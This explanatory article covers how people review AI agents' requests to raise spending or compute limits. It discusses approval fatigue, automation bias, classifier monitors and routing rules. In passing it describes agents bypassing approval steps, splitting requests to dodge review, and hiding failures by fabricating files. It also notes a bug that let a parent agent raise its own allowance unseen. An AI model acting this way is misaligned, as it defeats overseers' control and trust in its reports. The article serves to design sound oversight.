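# Human approval of AI agents' requests to raise resource limits

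## What happens when an AI agent reaches a resource limit

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use and what to do next. Agents fix bugs, search the scientific literature, run simulations and place orders, and nearly every step uses resources. The people who run them therefore set resource limits, which cap the money, compute, tokens or running time an agent may use in a task or period. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for the use of language models. Sometimes an agent reaches its limit before finishing its work, and somebody has to decide whether it may have more. The agent's request is called a limit-increase request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. If a second AI system answers instead, it is called a supervisor model.

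Ordinary programs have run under limits for decades. An operating system allots a program a certain amount of memory and processor time and kills it if it takes more. This works tolerably well because the code is written beforehand, so an engineer can measure what it needs. An agent, however, makes up its plan as it goes. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster argues that the right amount to spend therefore depends on what the goal is worth, and that an agent near its limit should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more, rather than fail as an ordinary program would. This is a proposal for research rather than a tested design, but it explains why agents request limit increases.

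Resource limits count different things. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, tracks tokens, tool calls and US dollars, and ends a run when any limited amount runs out. *Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental runtime, also counts bytes read and written, network traffic and processor time. Limits can also overlap. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends one limit for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, to catch a runaway loop, another for each task and another for each day.

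An agent that delegates work to other agents needs a rule for sharing its allowance. In *Concordat*, a parent agent gives up whatever it passes to a child, so the two can't both spend the same dollar. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could pass a child a negative amount and increase its own allowance without any reviewer seeing it. The developers fixed this bug in the next release.

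### Why a limit set in advance is sometimes too low

Limits exist because agents do exceed their budgets. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents. But a limit tight enough to stop a runaway agent will also stop some agents doing legitimate work, and the best measurements of how often this happens come from coding agents.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. When the same model repeated the same problem, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times its lowest. Nothing the researchers tried predicted token use well. Expert estimates of how long a problem would take a human developer correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). The models' own advance estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best,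 and every model underestimated. If the person setting the limit relies on the agent's own estimate, the agent will fairly often request more even when nothing has gone wrong.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that the cost of repeated runs of one task at one setting typically varies by a factor of about 1.34 (a geometric standard deviation). If costs follow the usual log-normal distribution, a skewed bell curve, a per-task limit set 34% above the median would cut off roughly one in six normal runs.

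A research agent that runs experiments on rented machines might have a compute budget of $1,000 a month, reach that limit on the 27th with an experiment unfinished, and ask for another $100. Bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the overrun if the agent does a few expensive runs than if it does many inexpensive ones. Assume that the $1,000 matched the expected cost of the month's work and that costs varied by the 1.34 figure for coding runs. With forty similar runs at about $25 each, the high and low costs would mostly cancel out, and chance alone would push the total $100 over in only about one month in fifty. With four runs at $250 each, it would do so in roughly one month in four. These odds are imprecise because they treat the runs as independent, and research runs may well be less regular than coding runs, but the difference between the two cases should hold.

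Reaching a limit is also weak evidence that more money would help. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a problem to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also generally spent more on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, perhaps because they cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them. So some of the agents that reach a limit are nearly finished, while others are repeating the same steps without making progress.

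The reviewer also can't assume that a capable agent knows which group it belongs to. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate at each step how much more they would need, as a range, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at estimating and alerting (a correlation of about 0.35), though the study found that training can improve the skill.

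Refusing a request can also be wasteful. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that fixed usage limits waste tokens on work that stops halfway, and that people rarely adjust a budget as a project progresses. If $1,000 has paid for nine tenths of a useful experiment, refusing the last $100 may leave the month's work without a result. The reviewer should still weigh only the $100 against the value of finishing, since the $1,000 is spent either way.

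### From the first charge to the decision

The process begins with measuring the agent's usage. Redpanda sells a gateway, software that sits between agents and the language models they call. According to Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, the gateway records the tokens, cost, model and user of every call and counts the usage against the agent's budget for the day, week or month.

The next stage is a warning, which Redpanda issues by default at 80% of the limit, or $800 for the research agent. The agent's requests still go through, but the gateway attaches a warning to its responses and the budget page flags the agent as near its limit. The page also projects the agent's total spending for the period by extrapolating from the complete hours or days so far. This is a good time to request a higher limit, because the agent can keep working while the reviewer considers the request.

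What happens when an agent reaches its limit depends on the product. Redpanda rejects the agent's calls with an HTTP 429 error, the standard web code for "too many requests", until the period resets. Customers following *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, from the data company Snowflake, write one small procedure that emails an administrator at, say, 80% of the budget and another that revokes access to the agent at 100%. Snowflake checks spending only periodically, so the cut-off can lag by up to eight hours, or two with a faster option. If the research agent were spending $10 an hour, eight hours would cost $80, most of the increase it was about to ask for. Anyone judging such a procedure should find out the lag before arguing about percentages. They should also find out what happens if the system can't read the budget or the current spend. In that case, Redpanda's gateway lets the call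 through.

Builders have three broad choices at the limit.

- **Stop.** The run ends. Docker's agent software leaves a message with the limit, the amounts and the exact setting to raise. This is convenient, but whoever can edit that setting can raise the limit without asking anybody.
- **Throttle.** The agent keeps working, more slowly. AWS recommends throttling for sustained heavy use and hard cut-offs for individual runaway sessions. Throttling also buys a reviewer time.
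- **Escalate.** The agent waits while somebody decides. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines escalation as passing the decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow, and resuming only when that authority responds. The software has to save the agent's state so that it can pick up where it left off.

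Whichever they choose, builders should enforce the limit somewhere the agent can't reach. AWS advises putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop, so that a cleverly worded prompt can't make the agent bypass them. *Concordat* applies the same separation to human approval. The model can request approval, but only an approver that the application supplies can grant it.

In most of today's products, a person files the request for a higher limit. nOps, which sells software for managing cloud and AI costs, has one of the more fully documented request forms. An employee who has run out of AI allowance opens the form and sees the current limit. The employee enters a new limit or accepts one that nOps suggests to cover projected spending for the period, then writes a justification. The reviewer sees the request beside the employee's actual usage of each model and can change the amount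 before approving it. On approval, the software sets the new limit with the AI provider, currently only for Claude Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's assistant.

Requests filed through this form ask for a standing increase unless the reviewer makes it temporary, in which case it comes back for review at the end of the month by default. A hurried reviewer who approves the request unchanged therefore raises the normal limit. The suggested figure covers projected spending, whatever the cause. If the employee has left something running in a loop, a projection based on recent use will include the loop's spending.

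At Bowdoin College, increases that members request through the form *Change Claude Funding or Usage Limits* last until the end of the month. Anyone who needs more after that must ask again, although a grant or other outside funding may justify keeping the higher limit. In Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, requests don't include an amount, so the administrator has to choose one. Users can't send a new request while one is pending, but they can send another immediately after a denial. In ChatGPT Enterprise, group managers with the right permission can approve or deny increases for their own groups, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

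These forms carry over to agents only in part. An employee will probably be embarrassed to ask a colleague a fourth time, but an agent can file requests at any hour and as often as its software allows. Paperclip, software for running a "company" of AI agents under a human board, is a closer example. According to Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it*, when spending reaches 100% of a monthly budget, the system pauses the agent, cancels its current run and leaves its tasks assigned to it. Going over the limit also automatically creates an approval request. The board can raise the budget and resume work, or keep the agent paused.

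If the board resumes work, the new limit has to exceed what the agent has already spent. A raise to $1,100 should give the research agent another $100 to spend, not another $1,100, and it is worth checking that any product works this way. Redpanda does this correctly by continuing to count spending already recorded in the period after an administrator edits the limit or replaces the budget.

### When nobody answers

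If a reviewer doesn't respond, for example because they are on holiday, the safest rule is to leave the resource limit unchanged. The agent saves its work and waits, and after a stated time the request moves to a second reviewer. Tallam calls the general principle fail-closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every relevant check has explicitly passed.

In Tallam's scheme, an escalated agent waits indefinitely for the authority to respond. A "pause", by contrast, can have a timeout, after which the agent continues from where it stopped. If a developer builds a limit-increase request as a pause with a timeout, a request that nobody answers is in effect approved. Tallam's "defer" also has a deadline, but when it passes the system evaluates the situation again and may escalate. Escalation with a deadline that triggers a new evaluation seems to fit limit-increase requests best. Tallam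 has tested the core of the policy engine but not the whole design with live agents.

If nobody responds to a pause in Paperclip, it lasts until the first of the month, when the spending count resets and the agent restarts automatically. The research agent would wait a few days, which is bearable. But an agent that hit its limit because it was stuck in a loop would also restart, with a full budget and possibly without anyone having looked at it.

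Spending can also continue past a limit when nobody responds to an approval request. Amazon's cloud customers can set up budget actions, automatic steps such as stopping machines when spending crosses a threshold. AWS's *Reviewing and approving your budget action* shows that such an action may stay pending until someone approves it, so spending continues if nobody does. In a more extreme case, a chief executive interviewed by Fortune (2026) had set his token wallet to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out, so nobody had to decide whether to raise his limit. Many of his staff had to ask for approval when they hit theirs.

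Under a closed default, a research agent can sit idle over a weekend, but an agent helping engineers through an outage may not be able to wait. The solution is to arrange an exception beforehand. Anthropic describes one way to do this, by recording the person's current limit, raising it only if there is a live incident number, and restoring the old limit when the incident closes.

### Approving an action, a cost or a limit

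Reviewers get three different questions that can look alike on a screen.

Approving an action lets the agent do one particular thing. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how the payments company can hold a payment or refund until a designated reviewer decides. An approved action then completes and a denied one changes nothing, so the reviewer knows what will happen. Administrators can require approval for some other actions only if an agent's key started them.

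Approving a cost means agreeing to a price for a stated purpose. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* gives the example of a $20 monthly hosting subscription for a customer pilot. The agent files a request with the supplier, the amount, the risks and the alternatives it considered, then stops work on that issue until the board answers. The board knows what it is paying for, though it may not know every detail of how the agent will use the hosting. The guide suggests requiring such a request for any one-off purchase of $25 or more and for every new subscription, whatever the price.

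Raising the limit allows future actions that nobody has yet described. It grants no new permissions in the strict sense, since in *Agent libOS* a budget governs how much otherwise permitted work may run and does not authorise the work. But it lets the agent do more of whatever it is already permitted to do. If the research agent may rent machines, query paid databases and start other agents, it can spend another $100 on any of these. It might sincerely say that it needs the money to finish the last experiment. But a monthly dollar limit restricts how much the agent spends, not what it spends the money on, so the agent could finish the experiment for $30 and spend the other $70 on something the reviewer would have refused. If the reviewer grants a standing increase, the agent can spend an extra $100 every month, or $1,200 over a year, long after the experiment is over.

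Problems arise when reviewers confuse approving an action, approving its cost and raising a limit. If a reviewer approves "run the simulation" without seeing the price, the cost goes unexamined. Raising the monthly limit to allow one known purchase also leaves room for later ones. When the agent can name what it wants and what it costs, the reviewer should approve that cost as a one-off and leave the limit alone. The agent should ask for a higher limit only when the work can't be itemised in advance, which is common in research.

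Limits also deserve the most care because they still work when the other controls have failed. Paperclip does not detect that an agent is about to spend money. The agent is only instructed to ask first, and Paperclip warns that a model that ignores its instructions can bypass the approval step. The monthly limit is meant to catch spending that was never approved. A reviewer who raises it weakens that protection, so even a small increase matters more than its dollar amount suggests.

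### How review goes wrong

A procedure with every step above can still fail because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's care as the number of requests grows. Most of the evidence concerns permission prompts, in which coding agents ask for permission to act, for example to run a command. Users approve most of these prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes that people often grant more than they should when prompts overwhelm them, and reports that most of the five commercial agents it examined ask often. Budget requests are rarer and usually bigger than requests to run a command, so reviewers may tire of them more slowly, but nobody seems to have measured this.

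Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. Suggested figures on a form encourage it, as does the "Blocked now" list in nOps. The list shows people who have run out of allowance, whether or not they have asked for more, with a proposed new limit and a generated explanation of why to grant it. Reviewers can open a request straight from the list, so they may be checking a machine's case for an increase that nobody asked for, even if the information shown is correct.

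Rubber-stamping is approving requests without examining them. Fatigue, automation bias and deference all lead to it. A junior reviewer, for example, may defer to an important project that requests more resources. Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from the log because careless and careful approvals leave the same entry.

A ratchet is a pattern in which a limit rises by small steps and nobody lowers it again. It can happen even when every reviewer is careful. Suppose the reviewer examines the research agent's request, finds it reasonable and grants a standing increase from $1,000 to $1,100. Two months later the agent asks for another 10%, which is now $110. The form shows a current limit of $1,100 and a modest increase, and a second careful reviewer may never learn that the limit was once $1,000. The obvious safeguard is to grant temporary increases, which lapse unless someone renews them.

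## How many requests a reviewer can judge

A reviewer who gets one limit-increase request a week can read the agent's logs, ask its owner what the money is for and take a day to decide, but one who gets two hundred a day can do little more than click a button. Whoever sets up the procedure needs to know roughly how quickly reviewers become less careful as requests increase, but nobody seems to have measured this for budget requests. The closest evidence is a large experiment on permission prompts in a coding agent.

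### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that users no longer approve each action. Instead, an AI classifier checks whether each action is acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused an AI agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was testing whether they would refuse this command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

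Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

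| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, people would have refused 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. Letting a command run only if both approved it would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. So a person placed behind a good filter added almost nothing here, and 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) also draws attention to the 11% that the classifier missed, though he agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe.

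One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. Its article also gives no count of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier wrongly refused in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between people as well as fatigue, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

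The testers weren't working on their own projects either, so they had no work at risk. Among real users' sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users picked their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

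The biggest gap in this evidence is that the testers judged commands rather than budget requests. Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command can see that it is dangerous, but an unjustified request for another $100 usually looks just like a justified one, because the difference lies in what the agent did with the last $1,000. Careful reading is therefore less likely to be enough, and budget reviewers could do worse than the testers even if they tire more slowly.

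### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the work plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. People evidently can refuse an agent, so it would help to know whether they will treat a budget request like a permission prompt or like a plan.

Neither figure directly measures how carefully users review requests. Most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different software library, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to ask for. The agent then submits another version. A user who rejects four plans in ten for such reasons could still approve one that would delete a database.

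A budget request, like a plan, is written in plain language and concerns a whole piece of work. But it tends to arrive partway through that work, as a prompt does, when the agent has stopped or is about to stop and somebody is waiting for the result. Personal preference is a common reason for rejecting plans, but reviewers rarely have one about budgets, because whether the research agent gets $100 or $130 makes no visible difference to the result. Reviewers will probably treat a budget request that appears as a figure with an "approve" button like a prompt, and the 39% is little reassurance.

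The measurements closest to budget requests concern small purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action, 12 approved the insurance and 11 the lounge pass.

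About two thirds of Yan's participants therefore refused each purchase, a far higher rate than the 13.6% for dangerous commands. The price was on the screen, the day involved only 18 decisions, and it was easy to see that nobody had asked for a lounge pass. Even so, about a third approved each purchase, and they weren't spending their own money. If an agent asks for money for something outside its task, and the request makes that plain, a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing. A request for more money for the assigned task is harder to judge.

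### What people do when requests pile up

Reports of damage by coding agents suggest that many users who face too many prompts stop looking at them altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. (A few reports involved both.)

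These reports can't show how often review fails, because people don't file bug reports about prompts that worked. They do suggest that review mostly fails because people switch it off. The chief executive whose token wallet refilled automatically whenever it ran out had, in effect, switched off review of a budget.

Some people who keep the prompts on also say they become less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because few people like to admit this. One interviewee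 had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all alike. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

Among the practitioners, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. That is reasonable, but budget requests can miss this extra scrutiny, since a fourth request for a modest increase on the same project is neither alarming nor unexpected. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

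Records of reviewers' behaviour agree with the self-reports. Coding agents propose changes to a program by opening pull requests, which a person reviews before the changes go in. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often the same people approved agents' pull requests over time. Approval rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by Devin, another coding agent. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, and the researchers think habit explains the rise better than growing trust in the agents does. But of the reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five points, 35% became stricter.

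### Why rare bad requests are easy to miss

If agents are well behaved and only one request in a hundred deserves refusal, even a rested reviewer may miss it. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect by having people look for targets in cluttered images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets people missed quadrupled, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that turned up more than 1% of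 the time and 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 0.13, which could easily be zero). But people wanted much more evidence before declaring that they had found a target (a difference of 1.80). Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true shift may be lower. In the same way, a reviewer who has come to expect good requests can still recognise a bad one but needs a stronger reason to refuse it.

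Telling reviewers to be careful probably won't stop them from missing rare bad requests. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe writes that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this tendency. Adding a second reviewer may not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which for a budget reviewer means refusing useful work.

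It is unclear how far these findings apply to reviewers, because judging one request at a time is closer to sorting items into categories than to hunting for a knife in a picture. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which people who got no feedback began to count borderline items as bad when bad items became rare, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The low-prevalence effect was also stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Budget reviewers seldom learn that, so the effect may be weaker for them. The feedback they do get is probably lopsided, though, because engineers complain when a refusal leaves their agent idle, but nobody complains when an agent wastes $100.

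### Working out the load

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each agent makes 4 limit-increase requests a day, and a careful decision takes 3 minutes. Reviewing all 200 requests would take 10 hours a day, which is more than a full-time job. If only one request in ten goes to a person, the reviewer gets 20 and needs 1 hour.

The 3-minute review time is an assumption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that no review time is right for every kind of decision, and recommends measuring how long reviewers take to get the evidence. If the reviewer has to look through logs and each decision takes 10 minutes, 200 requests need more than 33 hours and 20 need 3 hours and 20 minutes. The same work points out that a percentage isn't a policy until someone has worked out how many cases it covers. At 3 minutes each, reviewing one request in ten takes an hour with 50 agents and 10 hours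 with 500.

An overloaded reviewer won't necessarily have a backlog, because approving everything is quick. The participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, a reviewer could clear 200 requests in about 27 minutes.

There is little evidence about how many requests people can keep reviewing each day over months. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports a median of 6.5 pull request approvals per reviewer per day at one financial technology startup, where reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests. Its data can't show how closely reviewers read the code. A pull request usually takes longer to judge than a budget request should, so 20 budget requests a day doesn't seem unreasonable, but the evidence comes from one small firm.

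It makes sense to start with the reviewer's available time and work out how many requests they can judge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, at each level of risk, over a set period. A reviewer who has an hour a day and needs 3 minutes per request can judge at most 20 a day. The next step is to reduce the 200 requests to 20.

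*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer fewer requests can be safer, even though the reviewer can't refuse requests they don't see. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so safety is highest at some point short of sending everything.

Whether that holds depends on how good the filter is. If Anthropic's refusal rates are a rough guide and a day's queue counts as one long session, a reviewer who reads all 200 requests might catch 17% of the bad ones among the first 50 and 5% of those among the other 150, for an average of 8%. A reviewer who reads only 20 might catch 17% of the bad requests the filter passes on, so the filter has to pass on about half of all bad requests to match that 8%. If it picked one request in ten at random, the reviewer would catch under 2% of the bad ones. If it passed on 90% of the bad requests, the reviewer would catch about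 15%, nearly twice as many as by reading everything. Better information should raise all of these figures, but choosing at random would still be a poor way to save time.

A good filter should also make bad requests a larger share of the reviewer's queue, which ought to weaken the low-prevalence effect. In Yan's study, though, a shorter queue didn't by itself make people more careful. For 44 participants, a model decided the easy cases and passed on 10 actions, including all 7 that the user hadn't asked for. These participants approved 46% of the 7, compared with 40% among those who decided all 18 actions themselves. The gap may be chance, and 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone.

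### Deciding which requests reach a person

Reviewers would have fewer requests to judge if agents had higher limits or combined their requests. If coding costs vary as much as the earlier figures suggest, raising a per-task limit from 34% to 80% above the median cost would cut the share of normal runs it stops from about one in six to about one in 44, so normal runs would produce roughly a seventh as many requests. A runaway agent could spend more before it stopped. On a task with a median cost of $10, the limit would be $18 instead of $13.40, which seems worthwhile when the reviewer's time is scarce. If each of the 50 agents also had to combine its requests into one a day, reviewing them would take 2.5 hours instead of 10.

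For the remaining requests, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent go to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend without approval. That spending limit can serve as a size threshold for increases. Irreversibility is a less useful test because nearly all spending is irreversible. Agents are poor judges of whether they will finish, so it is safer to replace the estimated chance of success with facts the software can record, such as whether the agent has already had an increase for this task.

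In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent is running. They argue that people remain necessary because only the user knows what the user wants. For budget requests, this suggests spending a person's 3 minutes on those that depend on the user's goals. Software can check whether an increase is small and whether it is the agent's first, but it usually can't tell whether an experiment is still worth finishing after a competitor has published the result.

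The routing rules might look like this for the research agent, with its $1,000 monthly limit. The amounts are only illustrative.

| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| First increase for a task, up to $25, with under $100 of automatic increases so far this month | Software approves a temporary increase |
| Any increase that would take the month's automatic increases past $100 | Person, in the next batch |
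| Second increase for the same task | Person, in the next batch |
| Third increase for a task that has produced nothing since the first | Software refuses, and the agent's owner can appeal |
| Any increase needed for a live incident | Person on call, immediately |

Standing rules need to decide cases rather than refer them to the reviewer. In Yan's study, 35 people wrote rules for four kinds of action, including spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked only about 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for, compared with 60% among those who decided every action. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because participants approved them when prompted. Participants approved 24 of 56 prompts for kinds of action they had earlier said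 the assistant should never take.

Yan can't say why the rule-writers were more lenient, but the rules covered broad categories, which may have made "ask" the sensible choice. Whatever the reason, every "ask" goes into the reviewer's queue, so whoever writes the rules should estimate how many cases each rule will cover. They should also expect some mistakes from firm rules, since the "never" rules in the study blocked 11 actions that the task needed.

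Salerno and colleagues advise against letting software turn repeated approvals into rules, for example by automatically approving whatever the reviewer has approved ten times. Those approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A person should decide on each rule when they aren't rushed and can consider the total cost.

### Answering requests in batches

Requests don't have to interrupt the reviewer. The research agent gets its warning when it has spent $800 of its $1,000 limit, and if it spends $10 an hour, it has 20 hours of work left. A reviewer who answers requests at eleven and at four would nearly always reply before the agent ran out of money, except over a weekend.

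Batches also let the reviewer compare requests. If ten requests add up to $1,000 and the reviewer has $600 to give out, some have to be refused or trimmed. Refusing becomes an ordinary part of the job, and the reviewer has a reason to ask which experiment matters more. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents' budgets. The nearest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' file system, which holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users were interrupted less. Unlike file changes, though, spending can't be undone at that stage, so budget requests have to be reviewed before the money is spent.

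Reviewers still tire when batches are long. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Two batches of ten are therefore better than one batch of a hundred at the end of the week. The screen shouldn't offer a button that approves the whole batch.

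On some days there will be more requests than the reviewer can handle. Reviewers usually respond by speeding up, which the limit on load should prevent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing the rate of requests itself, so that too many requests would narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. For budgets, narrowing seems better, because a second approver doubles the work when there is already too much of it, and each approver may rely on the other. An agent that has used up its requests for the day could save its work and wait while its owner finds out why it keeps running short.

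### What the unreviewed requests depend on

In the example with 50 agents, 180 requests a day never reach a person. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) defends a similar arrangement for code, because requiring people to read everything limits agents to the pace of human review. But the safety of those 180 requests depends on the rules, the limits around them and any later checks.

Small automatic increases do little harm only if somebody keeps track of the total. With a $25 threshold, four increases a day would give an agent an extra $100 daily, when its $1,000 monthly limit averages about $33 a day. Across 180 automatic approvals, the organisation could commit $4,500 in a day without review. An agent can also split a large request into small ones, whether or not it means to avoid review. The cap of $100 a month on each agent's automatic increases deals with both problems. With 50 agents,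 unreviewed increases can total at most $5,000 a month, and the organisation can decide in advance whether it could afford to lose that.

If a supervisor model answers some of the 180 requests, the outcomes also depend on that model's judgment about budgets. The 89% in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how good that judgment would be, because the classifier was recognising dangerous commands, and the evidence that a budget request is unjustified may not be in the request.

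Finally, a person can review a random sample of automatic approvals afterwards. Checking five a day would take 15 minutes. If one in five approvals were unjustified, the reviewer would find about one a day and could fix the approval rule within a week. If one in a hundred were unjustified, the reviewer would find one about every 20 days and might not recognise it. Sampling can therefore expose a bad rule but will miss most isolated bad increases, so the cap on automatic increases has to be low enough that the organisation can tolerate the ones nobody finds.

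## What the reviewer needs to see before deciding

If routing rules cut 200 requests a day to 20, the reviewer has about 3 minutes for each. How well the reviewer can use that time depends on the information on the screen. The agent requesting the money usually supplies most of it, because the agent has the plan, the files and the record of what failed, while the reviewer may not have thought about the task since it was assigned.

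Agents underestimate the resources they will use and often can't tell when a task is beyond them, so even a sincere request may be wrong. Some of their reports are also misleading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid a failure, for instance by fabricating a file. The paper also warns that if developers count approvals as successes when they train the next model, agents could learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. That is a prediction rather than a finding, but if it came true, reviewers would have less reason to trust a well-written request.

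Fluent writing can cause problems even without such training. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review article, argues that when a language model gives a coherent recommendation, people put less effort into thinking of alternatives and are more likely to accept it uncritically. Short requests can hide just as much. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a request for "$100 for compute" learns little about what the agent would run.

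### Missing a problem and following bad advice

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation psychology. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her group's work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

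The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%. Students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

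Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and following bad advice a commission error. Suppose a research agent has been rerunning the same failed job for a week and its budget request leaves this out. A reviewer who misses the problem because they never open the log makes an omission error. A reviewer who has the log on the screen, showing twelve identical failures, and approves the suggested $100 anyway makes a commission error. Software can prevent many omission errors by putting the failures on the screen. Commission errors are harder to prevent, because Skitka's students followed bad advice even with the correct reading in front of them.

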